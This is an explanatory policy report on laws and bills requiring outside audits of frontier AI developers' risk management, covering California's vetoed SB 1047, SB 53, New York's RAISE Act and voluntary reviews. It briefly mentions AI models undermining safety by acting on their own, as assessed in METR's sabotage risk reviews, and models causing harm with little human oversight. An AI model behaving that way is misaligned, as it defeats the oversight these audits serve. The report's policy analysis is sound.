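# Laws and bills that require outside review of how frontier AI developers manage risk

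## What outside review of risk governance is, and what a law must settle to require it

In an external review of AI risk governance, a party outside the company assesses how an AI developer manages the severe risks its models may pose. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. Risk governance means the policies, roles, controls and decisions the developer uses to identify and handle them. Most such review has been voluntary. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required an annual audit, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois enacted the first such requirement in July 2026.

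Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Legislators need a more precise definition, which they usually base on the computing power used to train a model. They usually also add a financial test, such as annual revenue, to identify the large frontier developers. The thresholds differ from law to law.

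### What a framework contains

A reviewer usually starts by examining the developer's frontier AI framework, a written set of protocols for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on the format.

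METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) for an imaginary developer. It has chapters on safety and security mitigations, standards for testing models, monitoring after release, independent external assessors, reports on each model, and who in the company is responsible for each risk. Real frameworks vary, but many have a core of if-then rules. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, sets capability thresholds, including one for biological threats, and pairs them with four levels of deployment safeguards and four levels of security, from basic measures up to the strictest the company has.

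Developers add promises about procedure to that core. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, keep a named officer in charge of the policy, run a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and update its board on those reports each quarter. An outsider with access to the files could check most of that in an afternoon, but it would be harder to check whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

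### Why a company's own account may not be enough

Most information about whether a developer follows its safety framework comes from the developer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an information asymmetry between the people who implement the framework and nearly everyone else, including customers, governments, the public, the company's own board and employees who work on other things. The asymmetry also affects rival developers, because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released.

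Companies do admit to failures. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its policy in the first year by finishing one round of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged that all of these failures posed minimal risk. That may be right, but an outsider would want someone other than the company to make that judgement.

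The August 2026 Risk Report contained a more serious case. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The Next Web's headline gives the scale: *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is mostly critical, but he came away with a better opinion of the company because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to admit them. That seems fair, but a company can disclose only the problems it has noticed, and this gap lasted eleven months.

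Checks inside the companies also appear limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. Seven of the twelve received zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The scores are based on what companies have documented, so a company with a good but undocumented audit team would also score badly.

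Governments can require outside review and still let developers write their own risk management frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends leaving the design of risk management to developers because they hold much of the technical expertise, provided that public bodies can verify what the companies claim.

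### Three things that "audit" can mean

Suppose a framework requires the developer to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back if it scores above a set threshold. Three different pieces of work go by the name of "audit" here:

- A model evaluation is the test itself. Someone puts tasks to the model and scores what comes back.
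- In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company ran the test, on the right version of the model and before the release date, and whether it acted on the score as the framework requires. The auditor needs records and access to staff, and hardly any biology.
- In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the test would catch a dangerous model, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the safeguards behind it would work.

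A developer can pass a compliance audit with a useless test, and fail one with an excellent test that it finished three days late.

Anthropic's biological threshold shows why the difference between compliance and adequacy matters in practice. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Since a revision in May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report concedes that Anthropic's models may give relevant actors significant uplift but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the revision was meant to track the threat of concern better. Mowshowitz thought the new wording reasonable as a main scenario but worried about the routes it leaves out. A compliance auditor could not settle that dispute, because the auditor would only check whether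 the company had applied the threshold in force.

Adequacy assessment addresses the most important question, but it needs scarce expertise and rests on judgement. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an outside assessor, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Another competent assessor might have judged the same evidence more favourably. It would be hard for a legislature to attach a fine to such a finding without a long argument about who was right, which is one reason to expect mandates to favour compliance assessment.

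Homewood and colleagues call the check a "compliance review" when a company volunteers for it and a "compliance audit" when it is made against legal duties. Audits tend to be more formal and to give more assurance, but the activity is the same, and "compliance audit" can be used for both.

### The choices every mandate must make

A company that commissions its own review sets all its terms. A legislature that requires a review must set those terms itself or knowingly leave them to the company. It must settle which developers need a review, who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor examines, who reads the report, and what happens if the audit finds problems or is never done.

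Which developers a law should cover depends partly on cost. Homewood and colleagues point out that some of the expense of a review stays the same however narrow its scope, so a duty that a very large company could easily afford could be too expensive for a small one. The law must also settle when the duty begins. A duty that began with public release would not cover models kept for internal use only. Mowshowitz notes that the August 2026 report describes one such model, which Anthropic rates as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5.

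If a developer picks and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer. Large audit firms want to keep large clients, and a small firm may get most of its income from one AI developer. A law can respond by setting conditions on independence, licensing auditors, or taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. Anthropic already sets conditions for reviewers of its Risk Reports. They must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff, and they must not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies.

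A law that requires outside review must specify whether the reviewer assesses compliance, adequacy or both, and which document the reviewer uses as the standard. Anthropic, for example, has two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, serves for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The framework also covers offensive cyber capabilities, for which the voluntary policy sets no threshold. An auditor could clear the company on one document and learn little about the other.

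A law must also settle how deep the review goes. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might use into four tiers. Structural sources include organisation charts and board minutes; procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails; operational sources include staff interviews and sitting in on meetings; and technical sources range from system logs to the models themselves. An auditor can confirm from structural sources alone that a company has a chief risk officer, but needs interviews and emails to find out whether that officer has ever been able to stop a release.

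The report may go to the public, a regulator, the board, or nobody outside the company. Full publication can expose security weaknesses and trade secrets, so laws tend to allow redactions, but readers may then suspect that the developer has cut the embarrassing parts. Anthropic's procedure for reviews of its Risk Reports partly addresses this by having the reviewer see an almost complete version and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable.

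Finally, a law must settle what happens after an audit finds a problem. The finding could oblige the developer to fix the problem, delay a release, or pay a penalty, or it could require nothing. The law also needs a separate consequence for failing to commission an audit, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid a bad finding would be to skip the audit.

### The case for voluntary reviews, and its difficulties

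Homewood and colleagues wrote for companies that might volunteer, but their paper is still a useful guide to what a law has to cover. They expect staff to be more likely to follow the framework if they know a reviewer is coming. A reviewer may also spot lapses that the company has missed, and the review gives outsiders, the board and senior managers some assurance that the company keeps its word. The evidence that expecting a review changes how staff behave comes from audits in other fields, where researchers have found that employees perform better when they anticipate one. This plausibly applies to AI laboratories too, but nobody has measured it there.

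The difficulties are more concrete:

- Reviewers see sensitive material and can leak it. One study that the paper cites counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.
- Reviews cost money and management time.
- A reviewer can reach the wrong result, and a mistaken pass may be worse than no review because it gives false comfort.
- Staff may hold back, for fear of retaliation, out of loyalty, or because a record that the company knew of a hazard could help prove negligence in court.
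- Many commitments are too vague to check. OpenAI's first framework described its own risk thresholds as "speculative".

The paper proposes a remedy for vague commitments, borrowed from financial auditing, which is to translate each one into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. For example, a commitment to keep a safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release might become two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each launch. This makes the audit workable, but it also shifts much of the real decision to whoever writes the controls, which in the paper's scheme is the company or a firm it hires.

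The paper rates six kinds of firm as possible reviewers. The ratings are the authors' own judgement, and at least one of them is affiliated with METR, one of the evaluation firms under discussion.

| Kind of reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Low | Medium |
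| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm does well on every criterion. The firms that understand frontier models have never done compliance work, and accounting firms, which do it routinely, know little about the models. The paper therefore favors pairing them, for example by having an accounting firm hire an evaluation firm as a subcontractor, though this requires more contracts and makes it somewhat less clear who is responsible for the result.

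Options for disclosure include saying nothing, announcing that a review took place, publishing a summary, and publishing a detailed report with planned follow-up. Saying nothing may make staff more open with the reviewer, but it gives outsiders no assurance. Announcing only that a review took place is common elsewhere. Technology companies, for example, advertise security certificates but keep the underlying reports confidential. If a summary is published, the developer can cherry-pick what goes into it unless the reviewer writes it.

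The paper combines its options into three packages. In the "minimalist" one, an accounting firm reviews structural documents at a time the company chooses, the company publicly acknowledges the review, and no finding delays anything. This would give an outsider very little information. In the middle package, "more ambitious", the review is annual, and the company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. The paper considers both packages within reach for a leading developer's first attempt.

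### Whether the promised reviews have taken place

Homewood and colleagues report that two companies, Anthropic and G42, had committed to outside compliance reviews by 2025. Anthropic still has the commitment in its July 2026 policy. Roughly once a year, it will commission a third party to assess whether it met the policy's main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 promised annual external reviews when it announced its framework in February 2025.

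There is no public sign that either company has completed a review. Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments, as of 23 July 2026, lists outside testing of its models, external review of Risk Reports, and certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. That certification covers the standard's requirements, not those of Anthropic's own policy. The account lists no procedural compliance review. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025) still describes the audits as planned: "we will conduct annual external governance audits". Either company may have commissioned a review and kept it private. Anthropic's commitment, as worded, does not require it to publish the result, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review was kept confidential or never took place.

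METR has carried out adequacy assessments, the harder kind of review. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to undermine safety by acting on their own. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a successor report with access to an unredacted version, and in May it published its criticism of the research-automation argument (METR, 2026). These reviews assessed Anthropic's reasoning about risk but did not determine whether the company had followed its own procedures.

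Anthropic must obtain such a review only when a Risk Report both covers a model above a very high capability threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund considered those conditions narrow and concluded that the company would "effectively be grading its own homework". In April 2026 Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, request an external review of any Risk Report. The Next Web noted in its coverage of the missing filters that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

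## California's SB 1047: the annual audit that was vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The Senate passed an early version on 21 May 2024, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The Assembly then changed the bill considerably and passed it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. If he had signed it, California would have required outside audits of frontier developers almost two years before Illinois enacted its law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor.

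### Which developers the bill covered

The bill applied to developers based on the models they trained, regardless of revenue. A "covered model" was one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company also counted as a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Developers estimated these costs themselves, but the estimates had to be reasonable.

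The 10^26 figure matched the one in the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, and the dollar test was meant to exclude small companies, as Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, explained. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, could have changed the compute figures, but the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

*SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a committee hearing, estimated that the most advanced models in June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of the compute needed to reach the bill's threshold. On that estimate, the bill covered no existing model, and legislators were writing rules for the next generation of models.

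Some of the bill's duties would have applied before a developer began training a model, and others before it released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill would therefore have covered a model that a company kept for its own everyday work.

### The audit clause

Section 22603(e) would have required every developer of a covered model, from 1 January 2026, to retain a third-party auditor each year to perform an independent audit. The developer would have chosen the auditor and presumably paid for the audit.

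The bill required auditors to follow "best practices for auditors", which it did not define, and binding regulations from the Government Operations Agency. The agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue those regulations, a year after the audits were to begin. Unless it issued them early, auditors in the first year could have relied only on the best practices of a field that had barely started. The clause requiring auditors to follow the regulations also cited the subdivision on the agency's power over compute thresholds instead of the next one, on audits, though a court would probably have disregarded the error.

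The bill gave the auditor a right to unredacted materials "as necessary" but did not specify whether this included staff interviews or access to the models themselves. The depth of the audit would therefore have depended on the agency's rules, or on what the auditor could persuade its client to provide.

The report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
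- any instances of noncompliance, with recommendations for better policies and processes;
- a close assessment of internal controls, including which senior staff answered for compliance and how much authority they had;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The item on internal controls goes furthest into how a company is run, and a developer would have needed more than an organisation chart to satisfy it.

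The developer then had to publish a redacted copy of the report and send that copy to California's Attorney General. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law treats as confidential. It had to keep the full report for as long as the model remained available, plus five years. The Attorney General could get the full report on request, and the bill exempted that copy from California's public records law.

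The developer would have made the redactions itself. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, expected auditing to help keep redactions appropriate. An auditor could have compared the published safety protocol with the original. Auditing would have been a weaker check on the audit report, because the developer would have redacted it after the auditor signed it. At best, the following year's auditor might have noticed any inappropriate redactions.

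### What the auditor would have measured

The audit covered compliance with "this section", meaning all of section 22603. The section required developers to follow their own framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. It also required them to protect their models against theft, be able to shut them down, assess each model before use, keep records of their tests, report safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer.

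An auditor could have checked much of this from files, and the bill would have made this easier than it is under most voluntary frameworks. It required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. It also required test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests. These provisions address the complaint from Homewood and colleagues that many voluntary commitments are too vague to check.

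Other duties required judgement. The developer had to take "reasonable care" to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did things that would be crimes if a person did them. Reasonable care is a standard from ordinary negligence law, and Calvin described it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

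If a developer's protocol required it to test each new model's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, an auditor checking only the protocol would ask whether the company ran the test on time and acted on the score. The SB 1047 auditor would also have had to ask whether the test was a reasonably careful way to find out if the model was dangerous, whether the safeguards were good enough, and whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. The bill's compliance audit would have included these questions because the bill made adequacy a legal duty.

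The bill gave some help with that judgement. It listed four considerations as relevant to reasonable care, though not conclusive:

- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

The comparison would have been awkward for an auditor, who would have seen the client's protocol in full but competitors' protocols only in redacted form. The bill also set no assurance level, so a reader of the report could not have known how much evidence supported a favourable conclusion.

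### How the clause changed in the legislature

In early June 2024 the bill told developers to use third-party auditors "as appropriate", which did not clearly require outside audits. It also directed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to set up an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The privacy committee's amendments, prepared for a hearing on 18 June, made audits mandatory from 2028. Before using or releasing a covered model, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division.

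The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw that this gave the Division a lot of power. The Division would decide which models the law covered and, through accreditation, how strictly auditors applied it. The committee therefore put the Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community.

That arrangement ended over the summer. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked the Assembly Appropriations Committee to eliminate the Division, among many other changes. The letter did not discuss audits, but the June version had relied on the Division to accredit auditors. On 15 August the committee passed the bill with amendments that Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and other stakeholders, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The side-by-side text in LegiPlex's *California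 Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) shows that the audit clause had its final wording by 22 August.

| | Committee version, June 2024 | Enrolled bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2026 |
| Who could audit | Auditors with state accreditation | Any third-party auditor that met best practices and state rules |
| What the auditor produced | Certificate of compliance | Detailed report, with any noncompliance |
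| Effect on release | No use or release without a certificate | None directly |
| Who received the result | Frontier Model Division | Public and Attorney General (redacted); Attorney General on request (full) |
| State body in charge of audit rules | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency, with approval from a nine-member board |

The state kept power over audits despite the loss of the Division. Calvin notes that just before the August changes, the Division could issue only non-mandatory guidance to auditors. The final bill directed the Government Operations Agency to issue binding requirements every year "to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process". These had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

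The bill required the Board of Frontier Models to approve the rules before they took effect. The proposed board grew to nine members, five appointed by the governor and four by the legislature, and none could have a financial interest in a company it regulated. The agency could arguably have used rules on auditor independence to restrict who could audit whom, but it had no explicit power to license auditors, and no auditor could block a release.

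The August amendments also changed what auditors would look for. Earlier drafts required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and the amendments replaced this with reasonable care. "Reasonable assurance" referred to the developer's duty, not to the assurance level of an audit.

### Penalties for developers and auditors

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue a developer for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the caps would have been $20 million and $60 million. These penalties would have applied only to a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. The August amendments added this limit in response to concerns about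 premature enforcement.

A developer that never hired an auditor would therefore have paid no civil penalty, unless the omission led to harm or imminent danger. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, but supporters and critics described that power differently. In a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) thought the Attorney General kept broad authority to enforce the whole bill through injunctions, even before any harm. On that reading, a court could have ordered the developer to get an audit. Calvin stressed that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. It would be hard to show that a missing audit report threatens such injury.

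A finding of noncompliance would have had no automatic consequences. The developer would not have had to adopt the auditor's recommendations or delay a release. The finding would still have mattered indirectly, because the Attorney General could read it and it could serve as evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

In some ways, auditors would have faced more legal risk than the developers they audited. An auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in the report, or who intentionally or recklessly violated other parts of the audit clause or the state's regulations, would have faced a civil penalty even if nobody was harmed. The bill capped penalties at $100,000 for a repeat violation and $10 million in total for related violations.

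The penalty provision was poorly drafted. It singled out paragraph (6) of the audit clause, which covers the developer's publication of the report, although the ban on misrepresentation is in paragraph (7). The slip probably mattered little, since a knowing misrepresentation is also an intentional violation. The $50,000 cap for a first offence referred only to the section on operators of computing clusters, which left the maximum for a first-time auditor unclear. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* puts it at $50,000 per violation. These sums are small compared with the fees a large audit firm might hope to earn from a frontier developer, although a public finding of dishonesty would also damage the firm's reputation.

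### Arguments over the audit clause

Most of the public fight over SB 1047 was about issues other than the audit, such as liability, open-source models and the shutdown requirement, so the case for the audit has to be put together from more general remarks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They wrote that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate governance structures would not be enough to change this. The committee also argued that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If so, an audit would burden an honest company with little more than the cost of the audit.

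Anthropic made part of the same argument in August, pointing out that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies kept to their safety plans. It also listed third-party auditors among the ways to make regulation adaptable while the field was changing fast, apparently reasoning that auditors can update their methods more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute.

The same letter contains the most specific criticism of the clause. Anthropic had not wanted the state to judge safety measures before any harm occurred, and it feared that the audit would reintroduce such judgement. The agency's safety guidance for developers was voluntary, but its rules for auditors were binding, and auditors had to measure compliance with everything in the section, including "reasonable care". An auditor might therefore treat the voluntary guidance as the standard. Anthropic's best understanding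 was that this would not happen, but the ambiguous wording concerned it. It thought the clause could produce clear standards and a working audit profession if done well, but could lead to audits that missed "the core safety aspects of the bill" if done badly.

This objection is serious because courts usually decide what reasonable care required after an accident, once the facts are known. The SB 1047 auditor would have had to decide every year, in advance, in a field with few settled practices. Anthropic had reported in July that when it first applied its own policy to a product launch, it found many ambiguities, even though its leaders had spent months drafting the document. An outside auditor is unlikely to have found the task easier. Still, a wrong answer would have had limited consequences, because the auditor could not stop a release or impose a fine. It was more likely that the audit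 would produce a public finding that plaintiffs could use later, or that a cautious auditor would stick to the checklist items and say little about whether the safeguards worked.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) opposed the whole bill and urged a veto, arguing that its requirements were premature and would duplicate federal efforts. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

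### The veto

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover, not to audits, which his veto message does not mention. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

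Newsom's complaint about "stringent standards" for even basic functions might cover the audit, along with every other duty in the bill, but he did not single it out. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the audit rules, only when he described what the bill did. He also agreed with Wiener that developers must adopt safety protocols and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The veto is therefore poor evidence that a governor of California would reject an audit mandate as such, though none of this amounts to approval of the audit clause.

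The objection about small models had some merit. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the law would still not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train, however dangerous it was. The privacy committee had recognised in June that fixing this might take new legislation. But the objection applies to most laws on frontier AI, because they also use compute to determine which developers are covered, and a legislature could address it by changing the thresholds without changing the audit.

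Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported. Newsom then convened a working group to draw up a policy framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year.

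## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: audit duties proposed and removed

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December. Versions of both bills from 2025 would have required annual outside audits, but neither final law requires them.

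### The working group's recommendation

The working group that Newsom convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their principle was "trust but verify," meaning that developers should disclose how they manage risk and outsiders should check.

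The group considered third-party risk assessment essential because developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand their own technology. It argued that thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs, and that their more varied backgrounds lead them to notice different things. It added that outsiders have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

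The last of these advantages is hard to reconcile with an audit mandate. The group distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", who evaluate models under contract to the developer. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays closely resembles a second party. The group also seems to have been thinking mainly of model evaluation, since thousands of volunteers could not realistically inspect a company's board minutes. Its report therefore supports outside scrutiny in general more clearly than it supports an annual compliance audit.

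### The audit clause of July 2025

SB 53 had no audit requirement when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee on 16 July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) thought the bill left out a key part of the working group's advice, and compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to add annual audits from 1 January 2030. They would have applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had annual revenue above $100 million.

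The auditor would have had to report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety and security protocol during the past year, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. The second requirement would have helped expose vague promises. For example, if a developer had promised to test new models for biological risk "where appropriate", the auditor would have had to report that no one could determine whether it had done so.

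The clause required only a compliance audit, not an assessment of the protocol's quality. The committee hoped that auditors would also evaluate the developer's methods for reducing catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required the auditor to judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

Developers would have had to give the auditor everything they produced under the act, plus any other material reasonably necessary. The audit team would have needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in model safety. Homewood and colleagues favoured a similar mix of expertise for voluntary reviews.

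Few people would have seen the audit's findings. The bill would have required the developer to keep the full report for five years, but not to publish it or send it to the state. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have had to send the Attorney General a high-level summary, which the bill exempted from the public records law. The Attorney General would then have included anonymised, combined information from the summaries in an annual report, so a reader might have learned that a developer had broken its protocol but not which developer it was.

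The penalties were small, though they would have applied even if no harm resulted. A developer that knowingly skipped its audit could have faced a penalty of up to $100,000, which may well be less than an audit would cost. An auditor who broke the rules could have faced a penalty of up to $10,000.

The committee chose 2030 to give what it called the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. During the working group's consultation in March 2025, commenters had said that evaluation standards were lacking and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The committee accepted that the market was immature but thought the mandate would help it mature, reasoning that government can encourage markets that serve the public when economic forces do not.

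### How the clause disappeared

The audit clause stayed in the bill for about six weeks. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), dated 26 August, still lists it among the bill's sections. On 29 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted to pass the bill with amendments, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The amended text of 2 September had no audit clause. Legislators amended the bill once more on 5 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

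In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the audit first among the provisions that legislators had cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The committee did not say who had raised concerns about audits. A newsletter article, *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*, reported that technology firms had called the audits overly burdensome, but did not name the firms.

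The opponents' letters in the July analysis predate the clause, so they do not settle the matter. In those letters, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked that developers publish only a high-level summary of their evaluations and of third-party involvement, "if any", which is close to what the enacted law requires.

According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the industry made its case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public, which may be why so little is on record. But OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August, asking him to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would presumably have exempted them from the audit too, but Transformer does not connect the letter with the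 audit clause's removal.

Governor Newsom's staff may have asked for the audit duty to be removed, but testimony from Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, does not show that they did. Billen said at a hearing on 11 September that the "final round of amendments" came from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders, but that round was apparently the one of 5 September, after the audit had been removed. Nobody at the hearing, including the bill's supporters, mentioned the audit, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The duty would not have begun for more than four years, so it was probably easy to give up in exchange for the governor's signature.

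### New York's RAISE Act

New York adds a letter to a bill's number each time legislators amend it, which helps date the removal of the audit requirement there. *AI Audits*, a memo from about September 2025 on a personal website, gives the fullest account of the requirement. According to the memo, version A of the Assembly bill, A6453, required an annual third-party audit, a review of internal controls and a certification signed by the lead auditor, all of which had been in SB 1047. Version B had no audit requirement. The legislature passed version B in June 2025, so by this account the requirement never reached the governor.

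Two other sources imply that the audit requirement lasted longer. California's privacy committee wrote in July that the RAISE Act, which had just passed, required independent audits, but its footnote links to version A. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York passed the requirement, then "quietly stripped" it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The memo is not a strong source, but its chronology is more convincing because it compares the two versions directly. Industry pressure could still explain the change, though *Show Your Work* does not identify which companies sought it, and the memo suggests only that dropping audits makes such bills easier to pass.

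Version B of the RAISE Act still required developers to publish a redacted protocol, review it every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They also had to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, although no third party had to repeat them.

Hochul signed the act after agreeing on changes with legislative leaders. The 2026 amendments brought it close to SB 53 and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but did not restore the audit requirement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's law with California's and Illinois's as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

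### Describing outside review and having to obtain it

SB 53 still requires large frontier developers to disclose how they use third parties. The enacted law defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved.

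The legislature weakened several other provisions that would have helped outsiders check a developer's claims:

| | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Disclosure about outside evaluators | Their access before release, their independence, and any limits on their work or on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
| Whether outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments | Developer had to describe this | No such requirement |
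| False statements about compliance | Banned | Banned, except for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty for a violation | $10 million | $1 million |

On outside review, SB 53 requires only that a developer describe its approach and truthfully disclose the result. A developer's framework could say that the company "may also solicit external expert input" about biological risks, a phrase that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes as an example of the vague commitments in existing frameworks. The company could then consult nobody outside, release its model, and comply by reporting that no third-party evaluators took part.

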